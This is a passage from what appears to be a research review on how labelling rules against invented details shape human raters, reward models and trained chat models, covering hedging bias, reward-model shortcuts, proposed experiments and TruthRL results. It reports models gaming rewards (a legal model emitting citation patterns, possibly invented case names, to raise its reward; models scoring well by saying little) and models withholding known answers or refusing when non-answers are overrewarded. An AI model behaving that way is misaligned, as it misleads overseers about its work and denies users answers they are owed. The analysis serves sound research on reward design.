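But the tone instructions also changed the content of the answers. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model in cautious mode replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and described how to make regular gin instead, which deserves a low score in any tone. The cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. The low scores therefore don't show that raters would mark down a good estimate for including the word "roughly".

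*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) may explain the crowdworkers' suspicion. It describes a quiz about the capitals of little-known countries, in which 25 participants saw only the opening words of an AI's reply and decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time after emphatic openings such as "I'm certain it's", and about as often after plain statements. After hedges such as "I think it's", they chose to look it up about 90% of the time.

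It is sensible for users to check hedged answers more closely than plain ones, because a hedge is supposed to signal that an answer needs checking. The same habit in raters biases their ratings. If they check hedged answers and accept plain ones, they will find more errors in the hedged answers, even if those answers contain fewer. A severe penalty for each error found then falls mainly on models that hedge.

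People can learn to read such signals better if they get feedback. In another version of the quiz, participants saw the AI's whole answer. They gained a point for relying on it if it was right, lost a point if it was wrong, and got nothing for looking up the answer themselves. They then found out whether they had been right. When the AI hedged only its wrong answers, participants learned within about 20 rounds to rely on confident answers 99% of the time and on hedged ones about 1% of the time. Raters can't learn this if they never find out which answers were correct.

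The same researchers looked for the bias in four public preference datasets. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones, so raters had chosen about 47% of the hedged texts. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. They also chose plain texts more often than emphatic ones. The researchers concluded that raters are biased against uncertainty but not in favour of confidence. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a similar bias against hedging in reward models.

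The difference between 47% and an even split is small, and the bias may not be its only cause. Models may hedge more when they know less, so the hedged texts may have been worse answers for other reasons. The count also combines useful hedges with empty ones. A rater could reasonably like "Roughly two hours, judging by the distance" but not "it may vary, but possibly around two hours, though I can't be sure."

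### What a warning changes

A strict rule might make raters more alert to errors, or it might make them suspicious of everything. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) tested a mild version of such a rule with 419 people. Each person read 18 answers to general questions, of which six were genuine, six slightly false and six badly false. For example, one question asked what colour the sun looks from space. The genuine answer was white, the slightly false one was pale violet, and the badly false one was neon green, supposedly a secret kept by space agencies. About half the people saw a warning with every answer that it might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts. Everyone rated the answers' accuracy from 1 to 5.

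| Answer | Without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Slightly false | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Badly false | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered the ratings of false answers and left those of genuine ones unchanged, so it improved people's judgement. However, Nahar and colleagues cite earlier research in which warnings reduced trust in authentic news.

But the effect was small. Even with the warning, participants on average rated slightly false answers above the middle of the scale. A participant who rates the violet sun as fairly accurate won't mark it as an invention, no matter how severely inventions are ranked. A severity ranking can affect only errors that raters notice or suspect, and the errors they most often accept are slight fabrications.

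The experiment is weaker evidence about approximate answers. The genuine answers were true statements that the researchers had checked, so participants had little reason to doubt them. The warning might have reduced their trust more if the answers had been estimates with no source. Participants also couldn't choose a non-answer, and they risked nothing by trusting an answer, whereas a paid rater may worry about missing an invented detail.

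### How closely raters follow principles

Even raters who notice an invented detail may not give it the weight the instructions assign. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) studies the freedom annotators have in deciding which answer is better. In its example, a user feels tired and can't concentrate. An annotator who cares most about calming the user might choose a cheerful reply that promises nothing is wrong, while one who puts accuracy or referral to a doctor first would reject it.

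The researchers compared annotators' choices in two safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and one from Anthropic, with a set of written principles. They measured how annotators ranked the principles when these conflicted, and how often annotators arbitrarily went against the principles. They concluded that annotators had too much latitude and often used it arbitrarily.

Buyl and colleagues note that annotators usually get limited instructions, so a rater may go against a principle without ever having seen it. The finding therefore doesn't mean that raters ignore rules they have been given. A company with a long rule book and regular checks would probably see fewer departures. Still, given this finding, nobody can assume that a company's preference data follows its severity ranking.

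Some raters may have no settled preference for a labelling rule to change. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined 44 cases in which one person had scored the same answer at least twice, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated an accurate explanation of the rules of geocaching, a treasure-hunting game, once at 89 and once at 15. Another rated a neutral reply about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54.

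Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the scores of 87 and 54 as a "constructed preference", one that a person forms on the spot from whatever seems important. The neutral reply can seem balanced or evasive, and the score depends on which the rater has in mind. The researchers put 14 of the 44 cases in this group. In another 25, including the one about geocaching, they saw no sign of a real preference. These labels are the researchers' judgements, and because they picked only inconsistent ratings, the proportions don't show how common the problem is.

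Raters can also read "I don't know" as either honest or unhelpful. If they are undecided, the wording of the instructions may determine which they choose. A rule that opens with a warning about made-up facts would make honesty the obvious standard, while one that opens with the user's needs would make the same reply look evasive. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend designing the questions better where preferences are constructed. Stating how much each fault counts would be one way to do that, but the company would then be recording a preference it had largely set itself.

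### Ignoring the rule or playing safe

Raters could respond badly to a strict rule in two opposite ways. They might keep rewarding confident detail because they miss the inventions or don't care about them. Or they might choose a non-answer, which nobody can call false, because they can't check a claim and are afraid of being marked down for approving an invented detail.

The studies above fit the first possibility better. Their raters disliked refusals, often missed errors, and preferred long and assertive answers. But the studies did not test the conditions that would make raters choose cautiously, because none of the raters had been told that invented details were the worst fault, and none stood to lose anything by overlooking one.

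The break-even rule for a model's guesses also applies to raters. Suppose an employer reviews a rater's choices and deducts points for picking an invented answer and for picking a non-answer over a sound one. A rater who thinks an answer has a 20% chance of being invented should then pick the non-answer if the deduction for picking an invented answer is more than four times the deduction for rejecting a sound one.

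How often reviewers catch each mistake matters as much as the size of the penalty. A reviewer can show that a date is false by looking it up, but whether an estimate would have been more useful than "I don't know" is a matter of opinion. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of the invented details that raters let through, but object to only 20% of the unnecessary non-answers. Even if the penalties are equal, a rater who wants to avoid them should choose the non-answer whenever there is more than a 20% chance that the alternative contains an invented detail.

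Raters are therefore most likely to play safe when their work is closely reviewed, they can't look things up, and they have to make a choice. Letting them look things up or skip a question removes much of the pressure. Crowdworkers whose work isn't reviewed have little reason to play safe and will probably keep choosing the answer that sounds best. The same company could have both kinds of rater on different projects.

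A third outcome is possible if raters judge by tone. They would accept the confident "1 hour 52 minutes" because it doesn't look doubtful, and apply the severe-error rule to "roughly two hours, if I remember correctly" because the hedging prompts them to check it. Even though they were following the rule as well as they could, a model trained on their preferences would still learn to invent exact figures and stop admitting doubt.

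### AI raters

An AI rater has no contract to lose, but it might apply a strict rule more literally than a person would. Some evidence points that way. When Wu and Aji asked judges to score accuracy, helpfulness and language separately instead of giving an overall verdict, GPT-4's judgements of factual accuracy improved significantly, but the crowdworkers' didn't. An instruction to attend to accuracy helps only raters who can recognise errors, and GPT-4 recognised more of them than the crowdworkers did.

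When asked for one overall verdict, GPT-4 sometimes chose an answer with several major errors over a short correct one, even though its explanation mentioned the errors. The prompt listed both accuracy and level of detail as criteria, without ranking them. GPT-4 could therefore have favoured longer answers because it followed its instructions fairly literally.

AI judges with ordinary instructions don't seem to favour non-answers. Zhang and colleagues found that the judges in a common benchmark regularly picked a winner where people were divided. In some of these cases, the judges penalised models for refusing an unsafe request or asking the user to clarify a vague one. Buyl and colleagues found that GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed significantly from people in how they prioritised principles.

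All these judges are old models, and none was applying a rule that put invented details ahead of other errors. A newer judge's choices would probably depend on the exact wording of its instructions, since *UltraFeedback*'s truthfulness scale, read literally, favours "I don't know" and *HelpSteer2*'s correctness scale doesn't. A person might depart from either scale when the result seems silly, but an AI judge that read the scale literally would repeat the same verdict across the whole dataset.

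### Comparing two instructions

The best test would have raters judge the same pairs of answers under two different severity rankings. Several studies come close but also changed something else. Ouyang and colleagues reversed the order of priorities between training and evaluation, but applied the two orders to different answers.

Hosking and colleagues collected overall scores for the same texts from people who had just checked each text against the list of faults and from people who had never seen the list. The overall scores were almost always more closely related to the faults when raters had checked for them first. The human-written texts, in which raters marked the most factual errors, also dropped from third of five to last. This suggests that drawing raters' attention to faults makes them give those faults more weight, even when the faults aren't ranked.

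But the people who used the checklist supplied both the marks and the scores. Someone who dislikes a text may give it a low score and also mark more faults in it, which would strengthen the relationship even if the checklist had no effect. The researchers saw signs of this elsewhere, when raters who were shown a text written for a different prompt marked it as less factual, although its facts hadn't changed. The drop in the human-written texts' average score, from 3.62 to 3.50, is also small.

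For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025), Dsouza and Kovatchev had 33 annotators score answers one at a time and, on a separate occasion, choose between the same answers in pairs. Only the format changed, and the instructions were deliberately general both times. Annotators' preferences matched their own across the two formats 60% of the time, hardly more than the 59% of the time that two different annotators made the same paired choice. An experiment on the rule about invented details would have to separate its effect from this much ordinary variation.

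A direct experiment could work as follows. Researchers would collect questions with known answers and write four replies to each: the exact fact, a sound approximation, a false invented detail and "I don't know". They would pair these replies and randomly assign raters to one of three groups:

- raters in the first group choose the more helpful reply;
- raters in the second apply an invention-first rule;
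- raters in the third choose the more helpful reply twice, some weeks apart, to show how much choices vary under the same instruction.

Half the raters in each group would be allowed to look things up. Half would also lose part of a bonus if a reviewer found that they had preferred a response with an invented detail, to test whether fear of a penalty changes the result. Raters would highlight any detail they believed to be invented, which would separate errors they missed from errors they noticed and forgave. The researchers could test AI judges under the same conditions.

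The main outcome would be how often "I don't know" beats the sound approximation, and how much the strict rule changes that figure. The researchers would compare it with how often "I don't know" beats the invented detail, since the rule is supposed to change only that. The possible results correspond to the explanations above:

| How raters respond to the strict rule | Non-answer against invention | Non-answer against approximation |
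|---|---|---|
| They apply it as intended | Wins more often | No change |
| They ignore it or miss the inventions | No change | No change |
| They play safe | Wins more often | Wins more often |
| They suspect only cautious wording | Little change | Wins more often |

The experiment needn't be large. If raters prefer non-answers to approximations 20% of the time under the helpfulness instruction and 30% under the strict rule, about 300 independent judgements of such pairs in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The experiment would need more judgements if each rater judged many pairs, because one person's choices tend to resemble each other, and more still to compare raters who could look things up with those who couldn't.

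## Whether reward models penalise whatever looks invented

A reward model's input does not include what raters looked up, so the model may simply learn to give lower scores to responses that contain exact figures, names, dates, quotations or citations. The presence of such details would then be a shortcut, a feature that predicts raters' choices without being the reason for them, and the model would penalise accurate details as well as invented ones.

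Nobody appears to have trained a reward model on text comparisons labelled under a rule that treats invented details as severe errors, and then tested whether the model penalises whatever looks invented. Tests of existing reward models mostly found that they score confident answers more highly, which looks like the opposite problem. But those models probably learned from data labelled under other rules.

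### How the shortcut could form

Suppose raters compare an exact crossing time with a vague answer such as "it takes a while", check the time, and choose the exact answer whenever they accept it as true. A reward model that can't tell true times from false ones can learn only how often exact answers win. The table applies the Bradley–Terry formula to a few cases. A negative gap means exact answers score lower than vague ones.

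| Exact answers that are true | True ones that raters reject | Exact answers win | Gap in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 20% | −1.39 |
| 50% | None | 50% | 0 |
| 80% | None | 80% | +1.39 |
| 80% | 40% | 48% | −0.08 |
| 80% | 60% | 32% | −0.75 |

The raters in the top row make no mistakes, but exact answers get a large penalty because most of them are false. In the bottom row, most exact answers are true, but they still get a penalty because raters distrust figures they can't confirm.

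The penalty is in one sense a reasonable prediction, because a reward model that can't recognise true crossing times has nothing better to rely on than how often answers with exact times won in training. The penalty does harm when the chat model later gets questions whose exact answers are mostly true, or when the penalty spreads to facts that the reward model could have recognised.

Reward models can recognise some facts because they start out as language models. *SparseRM* (2025) describes a small reward model built on the internal features of Gemma-2-9b-it, a Google model. The paper identifies the features that best separate preferred from rejected answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. It connects four of the top ten features directly with judging whether a statement is correct, and one is labelled "WRONG, untrue remarks".

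This is weak evidence that a statement's truth can affect the reward. Another listed feature is "Negation or disagreement". Correct answers about misconceptions often begin by denying something, so a model could do well on such questions by favouring denials. A feature labelled "untrue remarks" may also respond to text about falsehoods rather than false text.

A partly informed reward model would probably score well-known facts accurately but penalise obscure ones too heavily. It could learn to score the right year for the moon landing above a wrong one. For the year a small ferry service opened, it would have to rely on how often such details won in training. Chat models make more mistakes about obscure subjects, so that win rate would be low, and the reward model would penalise even a correct date.

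### Pairs that create the shortcut and pairs that prevent it

The training loss depends only on the difference between two answers. A pair in which both answers give an exact time therefore can't teach the reward model that exact times are bad in general. Other pairs can push in either direction:

| Winner | Loser | What the pair teaches about exact details |
|---|---|---|
| Vague answer | Made-up figure | Exact details lose |
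| True figure | Vague answer | Exact details win |
| True figure | Made-up figure | Nothing in general, only which figure is right |
| Labelled approximation | "I don't know" | A rough figure is better than none |
| Story with a precise invented time | Story with no details | Invented details win if the user asked for fiction |

A dataset made up mostly of pairs like those in the top row would encourage the shortcut. A company could build such a dataset by accident if it searched for questions that lead models to invent details, collected answers to them and told raters to reject anything unsupported. Pairs in which a true, specific answer wins would counteract this, and they work best when they cover obscure subjects as well as famous ones.

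Requested fiction is useful for a different reason. A reward model can score it correctly only by using the prompt, since an answer containing the same "1 hour 52 minutes" should win if the user asked for a short story and lose if they asked for travel advice. Training on preference data doesn't always encourage this much. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) predicted people's choices in seven preference datasets from numerical summaries of the texts, and including the prompt in the summaries didn't improve the predictions. The researchers suggest that answers often reveal what the user asked for. This may be true of a short story but not of a single sentence taken from one.

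However, reward models can respond to the prompt when it matters. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested five reward models, and GPT-4o as a judge, on the same replies with different stated motives for the request. For requests that look harmless, such as one for classic jokes, most of the models favoured full or partial answers when the motive was innocent and refusals when it was malicious. It should be no harder for a reward model to learn that a request for a story permits invention, provided its training data contains enough examples.

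### Two parallels from other kinds of training

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) shows how one-sided training data can make a scoring model penalise good answers. The researchers trained a language model to score the harmfulness of replies from 0 to 4. All its training conversations came from red-teaming, in which hired workers try to provoke a chat model into harmful replies. The scorer rated ordinary helpful answers as harmful, including explanations of why people should cycle to reduce pollution.

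The researchers blamed the lack of ordinary questions in the training data. In red-teaming conversations, a reply that does what the user asks is usually the harmful one, so helpfulness and harm are correlated. They trained a second scorer with 2,000 added examples of helpful answers, all marked as harmless, and this scorer gave the ordinary answers low harm scores.

Replace harm with invention and the parallel is clear. If detailed answers in the training data are nearly always inventions, a reward model may treat detail itself as the fault. But the analogy has limits:

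- The harmfulness scorer predicted a separate score for each reply. A reward model trained on pairs compares answers to the same prompt, so a tendency to mark down every answer to a certain kind of question would cancel out.
- Companies train general reward models on a mixture of tasks, which will usually include many detailed answers that win.
- Bianchi and colleagues used the scorer to evaluate chat models. They didn't use it as a reward, so the study can't show what its mistake would have done to a chat model in training.
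- A modest number of ordinary examples fixed the problem, so a company that checked for it could probably fix it as well.

Reward models' treatment of length is a parallel case. Earlier models tended to favour long answers, so the developers of several newer ones curated their data to remove this preference. *One Bias After Another* tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each model compared a wrong solution with a correct one, which was either fairly concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words).

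An older reward model based on DeBERTa, a small language model, chose the correct solution 49.5% of the time when it was concise and 83.7% when it was padded. AllenAI-Llama-8B, a newer model, chose it 81.2% of the time when it was concise but only 56.2% when it was padded. The three other newer models also did worse when the correct solution was padded.

The researchers conclude that trying to remove a bias can introduce the opposite one. Training against a surface feature seems to have left a penalty that also falls on correct answers, as a blanket penalty on exact details would. The comparison is imperfect because another language model wrote the padded solutions and may have introduced mistakes, but it does involve ordinary reward models rather than a specialised scorer.

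### Hedges lower the score even when they are justified

The same researchers measured how the five reward models treat uncertainty. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to right and wrong answers from four sets of questions. A sensible reward model, they argue, should rank the four versions in this order:

$$r(C) \ge r(C+U) \ge r(I+U) \ge r(I)$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $C$ is a correct answer, $I$ is an incorrect one, and $+U$ marks the versions that express uncertainty. This order omits non-answers but otherwise matches the one in OpenAI's Model Spec.

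All five models broke it. Overall, each preferred a plain wrong answer to the same wrong answer with a hedge. Hedging the correct answer also lowered their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one, by 22.6 percentage points on average. The table shows results for two of the four question sets, school maths and PlausibleQA (factual questions with plausible wrong options). The last column averages over all four.

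| Reward model | Hedged wrong beats plain wrong, maths | Same, PlausibleQA | Hedged right beats plain wrong, maths | Same, PlausibleQA | Accuracy lost to hedging, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 26.7% | 31.2% | 32.0% | 40.1% | 9.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 1.8% | 6.0% | 25.4% | 24.4% | 30.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3.3% | 23.9% | 47.1% | 62.8% | 23.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 5.6% | 62.6% | 35.1% | 77.7% | 22.6 |
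| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.7% | 8.3% | 26.5% | 66.8% | 27.1 |

The comparisons between two wrong answers show which answer the reward model prefers, but not how strongly. Those answers differ only in the hedge, so a model that took off a hundredth of a point for hedging would still choose the plain one every time. The comparisons between a hedged right answer and a plain wrong one are more informative, because the model chooses the wrong answer only if its penalty for hedging outweighs the credit it gives for being right. In 15 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the reward model chose the wrong answer more than half the time.

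AllenAI-Llama-8B was an exception on PlausibleQA, where it scored the hedged version of a wrong answer above the plain version 62.6% of the time. It scored the plain right answer above the hedged one in 84.6% of cases when it had ranked the plain answers correctly, but in only 23.5% when it had ranked them wrongly. That is close to what a developer would want, since the hedge gained value where the model's ranking was wrong. PlausibleQA is also the dataset most like the problem of invented details, because its wrong answers are chosen to sound likely. On the maths problems, the same model almost always scored the plain answer higher, whether or not it had ranked the answers correctly.

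The penalty on hedging was fairly simple to remove. The researchers averaged the model's internal activations for hedged answers and for plain ones, then subtracted the direction between the two averages before the model calculated its reward. The average accuracy loss fell to between −3.6 and 1.8 points, depending on the model, and general accuracy on RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models, stayed at 70.1%. Much of the penalty therefore seems to depend on the wording of the hedge and can be separated from the model's judgement of the answer. A penalty on exact figures might be harder to isolate, since figures are part of the content.

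### Stated confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found the same preference for confidence. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, an earlier version of the same test, and appended a random confidence score to each answer, from 0 to 3 for low confidence or from 7 to 10 for high. When the two answers were identical apart from the score, the reward models consistently chose the one with high confidence, whether the answer was good or bad. Giving the better answer a low score and the worse one a high score made the models choose the worse answer much more often.

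According to Leng and colleagues, preference datasets rarely contain prompts that ask for confidence scores. The reward models had therefore probably learned a preference from other wording and applied it to a format that raters had hardly judged. If a penalty on invented details generalises in the same way, reward models could apply it to citation styles or kinds of numbers that never appeared in the training pairs.

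The researchers then trained a reward model further on matched pairs. They ranked a good answer with high confidence above the same answer with low confidence, and reversed the order for bad answers. Afterwards the model preferred low confidence on the bad answers and told good answers from bad ones about as well as before. Pairs of this kind teach a model that the value of a surface feature depends on the rest of the answer, and it needs to learn the same about exact details.

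### Vague answers

Hedges and confidence scores change how sure an answer sounds, but not how specific it is. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think it's 1 hour 52 minutes" is just as specific as "It's 1 hour 52 minutes". A test of the blanket penalty has to vary how specific the answer is. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to doing this.

GPT-4o wrote pairs of answers to 100 questions, mostly about language technology. One answer in each pair made a few specific claims, and the other made many general ones. For example, the specific answer on the benefits of exercise was that it reduces visceral fat and so lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague one covered weight, body composition, health and well-being. Three people judged each pair, and four reward models scored both answers.

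The reward models favoured the vague answers considerably more often than people did, and their choice differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs. The researchers suggest that vague statements may attract fewer penalties in training data because they are harder to prove false. This matches the suspected shortcut, since vague claims gain if specific ones lose whenever a rater catches a mistake.

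The study didn't test that explanation, and others also fit the results. The vague answers covered more aspects of the subject, so the models may have rewarded breadth. All four reward models had also learned from the same collection of preference data, so their results aren't fully independent. An answer full of generalities also differs from an approximate one such as "roughly two hours", which is less exact than "2 hours 10 minutes" but still gives the user a figure.

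The same paper shows that a small imbalance in the training data may be enough to bias a reward model. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer used jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. Yet the reward models disagreed with people about jargon on more than half of the test pairs, usually by favouring it. This may be partly because even a slight preference decides the result when two answers are otherwise alike.

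Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced these biases by adding matched pairs in which the vague, padded or jargon-filled version lost. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% across the five features they studied, which also included list formatting and flattery.

Reward models don't always favour vague replies. Zheng and colleagues compared ways of declining a potentially harmful request, from a flat refusal to a deliberately vague reply that stays on topic but gives no usable instructions. The 480 people in their study liked the vague reply best of the refusals, but the reward models often scored it lowest. When the motive was malicious, several of the models scored flat refusals highest.

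The study is about replies that withhold information for safety, so it can't show how reward models score an honest "I don't know". It does show that they don't always favour vague wording. They seem to score vague wording higher when it looks like a broad answer and lower when it looks like a way of avoiding an answer.

### What the preference data contains

If reward models learn from people to favour confident answers, that preference should be visible in the human comparisons. Movva and colleagues looked for it without deciding in advance what to measure. They trained a program to find recurring differences between the two answers in a pair, had a language model describe each difference, and calculated how much it changed an answer's chance of being preferred, after controlling for length.

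| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate, in points | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Gives direct advice, asks no clarifying questions | +7 | 24% |
| LMArena (public votes) | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Reddit (forum votes) | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 | 12% |

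A reward model that fits these choices will learn to give lower scores to refusals and expressions of doubt, even if people disliked them for other reasons. Movva and colleagues note that a model can learn a feature that doesn't cause people's preferences.

None of the twenty sample features they list concerns exact figures, names or citations, but their method would probably have missed such a feature. They removed maths, coding and other questions with objectively correct answers, because correctness may dominate people's choices on those questions and the method's summaries of the text are unlikely to capture it. The remaining conversations were mostly about opinions and advice, where exact facts matter less.

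They also showed that relabelling data can change a reward model substantially. LMArena users vote against refusals even when the request is harmful. When the researchers relabelled those examples, safety scores on RewardBench 2 rose by 37% with no loss in overall performance. A company that relabelled its data under an invention-first rule could presumably improve or worsen how its reward model treats exact details just as much.

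### Why a taste for confidence doesn't settle the question

These findings seem to count against the suspicion about labelling instructions, because reward models that give hedges and refusals low scores won't push a chat model towards "I don't know". However, most of the preference data behind these models doesn't seem to come from labellers who followed strict rules about invention. The collection used for Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models includes HelpSteer2, whose correctness scale gives non-answers low scores. Reddit and LMArena votes come from users who followed no such rule. Of the published instructions discussed earlier, only those for LLaVA-RLHF strictly put avoiding invention first, and none of these studies tested its reward model.

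The findings therefore describe what reward models learn when usefulness counts for a lot. They can't rule out that a strict rule would produce a blanket penalty, but they do show that it would have to overcome an existing preference for confidence. If that preference comes partly from the underlying language models or from other data in the mixture, a small amount of strictly labelled data might only weaken it.

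A reward model can have both biases, because one concerns tone and the other content. Such a model would favour answers that sound sure but contain few specifics, such as "The crossing is comfortable and takes very little time." It would penalise a labelled estimate, such as "roughly two hours, judging by the distance", for both the figure and the doubt. A chat model trained with it could become vaguer without expressing uncertainty any more often.

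### Judges that get the rule in writing

An AI judge can read a rule against invention instead of inferring it from examples. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write guidelines for AI judges, using 100 example cases for each subject area. They tested several versions on those cases and kept the one that produced the most correct verdicts. One principle in their guidelines for factual questions puts invention first and tells the judge to treat implausible or unsupported specifics as hallucinations.

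Read literally, this comes close to a blanket penalty, since a judge without a search engine can't confirm most specifics. But guidelines produced in this way made judges better at picking the correct answer to factual questions in RewardBench 2:

| Judge | Without guidelines | With guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.8% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.2% | 64.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 69.1% | 84.4% |

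If the judges had rejected every exact detail, they would have rejected many correct answers, and their accuracy would probably have dropped. They seem to have used their own knowledge to decide which details were implausible. The improvement can't be credited to that one principle, though, because the guidelines also contain other principles and a procedure for comparing answers. The results also don't show how the judges treated honest estimates or non-answers.

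Yue and colleagues tested the guidelines against cases with known verdicts, so a rule that made judges reject good answers was less likely to be kept. A company's severity ranking may not have been tested this way. They also tried rubrics that a model wrote after seeing only the question. With these, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy on factual questions fell from 69.1% to 65.0%. They found that such rubrics often set rigid or superficial requirements that didn't suit the actual answers.

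### Rewards that check claims

A developer can also avoid the guesswork by checking each claim against a source and calculating the reward from the results. A true crossing time is then not penalised for looking invented. But this kind of reward can still favour saying little. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) points out that strict versions penalise unsupported content but not missing content, so a model can raise its reward by including only claims it is confident about.

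Counting supported claims has a different weakness, because a true statement that is irrelevant to the question counts as much as a relevant one. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examines one such reward, FactGRPO, which depends on the number of supported claims and the total number of claims. FactGRPO also has a term for relevance, but the paper finds that it contributes little.

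Some automatic checks test only form, so they can reward the appearance of evidence. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model trained with a reward that encouraged citations. The number of citation patterns per answer rose from 0.056 to 0.609. In one set of 84 evaluation items, a program found 12 case names, all of which passed a check of their structure. One of them, *Bowers v. Hardy*, resembles the real case *Bowers v. Hardwick*. The researchers caution that some of the names may be shortened forms of real ones, and that each needs checking before anyone calls it a hallucination. A blanket penalty on anything that looks like a citation would have the opposite effect to this reward, but it would also depend on form rather than truth.

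### A test with matched answers

To find out which kind of penalty a reward model has learned, researchers could test it on answers that differ in only one respect at a time. For each question, they would write a true answer and a false one, each in an exact and a vague version, then add a labelled approximation and "I don't know". They would also write a story prompt in which the user asks for invented details.

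The answers should be similar in length and tone, so that the reward model doesn't respond to differences in those instead. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite each answer to add a feature, then rewrite it again to remove the feature. They compared the two rewritten versions, so that any quirks of the rewriting would appear in both.

The table shows made-up scores for three possible reward models. The ferry takes two hours and ten minutes.

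| Answer | Discriminating penalty | Blanket penalty | Taste for confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Question: how long is the crossing?** | | | |
| "2 hours 10 minutes" (true, exact) | 2.0 | −0.5 | 1.8 |
| "1 hour 52 minutes" (false, exact) | −1.5 | −1.0 | 1.5 |
| "More than an hour" (true, vague) | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| "Less than an hour" (false, vague) | −1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| "Roughly two hours, judging by the distance" | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
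| "I don't know" | 0.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| **Request: write a scene on the ferry** | | | |
| Scene with a crossing of 1 hour 52 minutes | 1.5 | −0.8 | 1.5 |
| Scene that gives no time | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The scene's scores can't be compared with those for the question, because the prompts differ. Three differences are enough to tell the models apart:

| Difference in score | Discriminating penalty | Blanket penalty | Taste for confidence |
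|---|---|---|---|
| True exact minus false exact | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| True exact minus true vague | 1.2 | −1.5 | 1.0 |
| Labelled approximation minus "I don't know" | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.3 |

The discriminating model scores true figures above false ones and still rewards precision when it is correct. The blanket model lowers the scores of exact figures whether they are true or false, so a true but vague answer scores higher than a true and exact one. It also scores "I don't know" above the estimate. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, it predicts that raters would choose the estimate 38% of the time, while the discriminating model predicts 82%. The model that favours confidence gives high scores to nearly any exact figure and low scores to non-answers.

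The scene tests whether the penalty depends on the prompt. The discriminating model scores the version with the invented time 0.9 higher than the version without it, while the blanket model scores it 1.5 lower. If a reward model separates true from false figures in answers to the question but marks down the detailed scene, it has learned something about truth but not which prompts require it.

Researchers should run the test separately on well-known and obscure facts. A reward model can't distinguish true from false figures for facts it hasn't learned, so on obscure facts even a good one would score the true and false exact answers about equally, and it should score a labelled approximation higher than either. A penalty on exact figures would be much less worrying if it applied only to obscure facts than if it also applied to well-known ones, such as the boiling point of water.

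Testing finished reward models would show which penalty they have but not what caused it. To find the cause, researchers could extend the rater experiment outlined earlier by training two reward models from the same starting model, one on the helpfulness group's choices and the other on the invention-first group's. Any extra penalty on true exact answers in the second reward model would then be due to the rule. If the difference between the two models' scores had a standard deviation of 2 points across questions, about 350 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.3 points. The researchers would also need to repeat the training several times, because two reward models trained on identical data can differ by chance.

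## What models trained on such signals do

Training that penalises invented details reduces them, in some experiments by more than half. Whether the model then gives more correct answers, less detailed answers or more non-answers depends on what else the reward measures. The experiments below changed reward formulas, example answers or prompts. None compared two sets of rater instructions, so they show how chat models respond to a penalty but not whether a labelling rule would create that penalty.

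### The reward for a non-answer

The most direct evidence comes from *TruthRL*. One of its experiments trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on factual questions and gave it search results to work from. A right answer always earned 1 point and a wrong one always lost 1 point, while the reward for "I don't know" varied. The table's second column applies the break-even formula to each reward, and some of the other figures are calculated from the published scores.

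| Reward for "I don't know" | Chance of being right needed | Correct | Wrong | Non-answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from −1 to 0 increased non-answers by 23.8 points. Most of these replaced wrong answers, which fell by 20.1 points, while correct answers fell by 3.7. Raising the reward to +0.5 added another 9.7 points of non-answers, but 6.1 of those points replaced correct answers.

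A developer can therefore make a model withhold things it knows just by rewarding non-answers too highly. A moderate reward did not have this effect here. But the researchers set the rewards by hand and used questions with known answers, so raters' mistakes did not affect the results.

The training algorithm partly explains why the model didn't stop answering. It samples several replies to the same question and compares each one's reward with the group's average. "I don't know" scores above average and becomes more likely if the other replies are all wrong, but scores below average and becomes less likely if enough of them are right.

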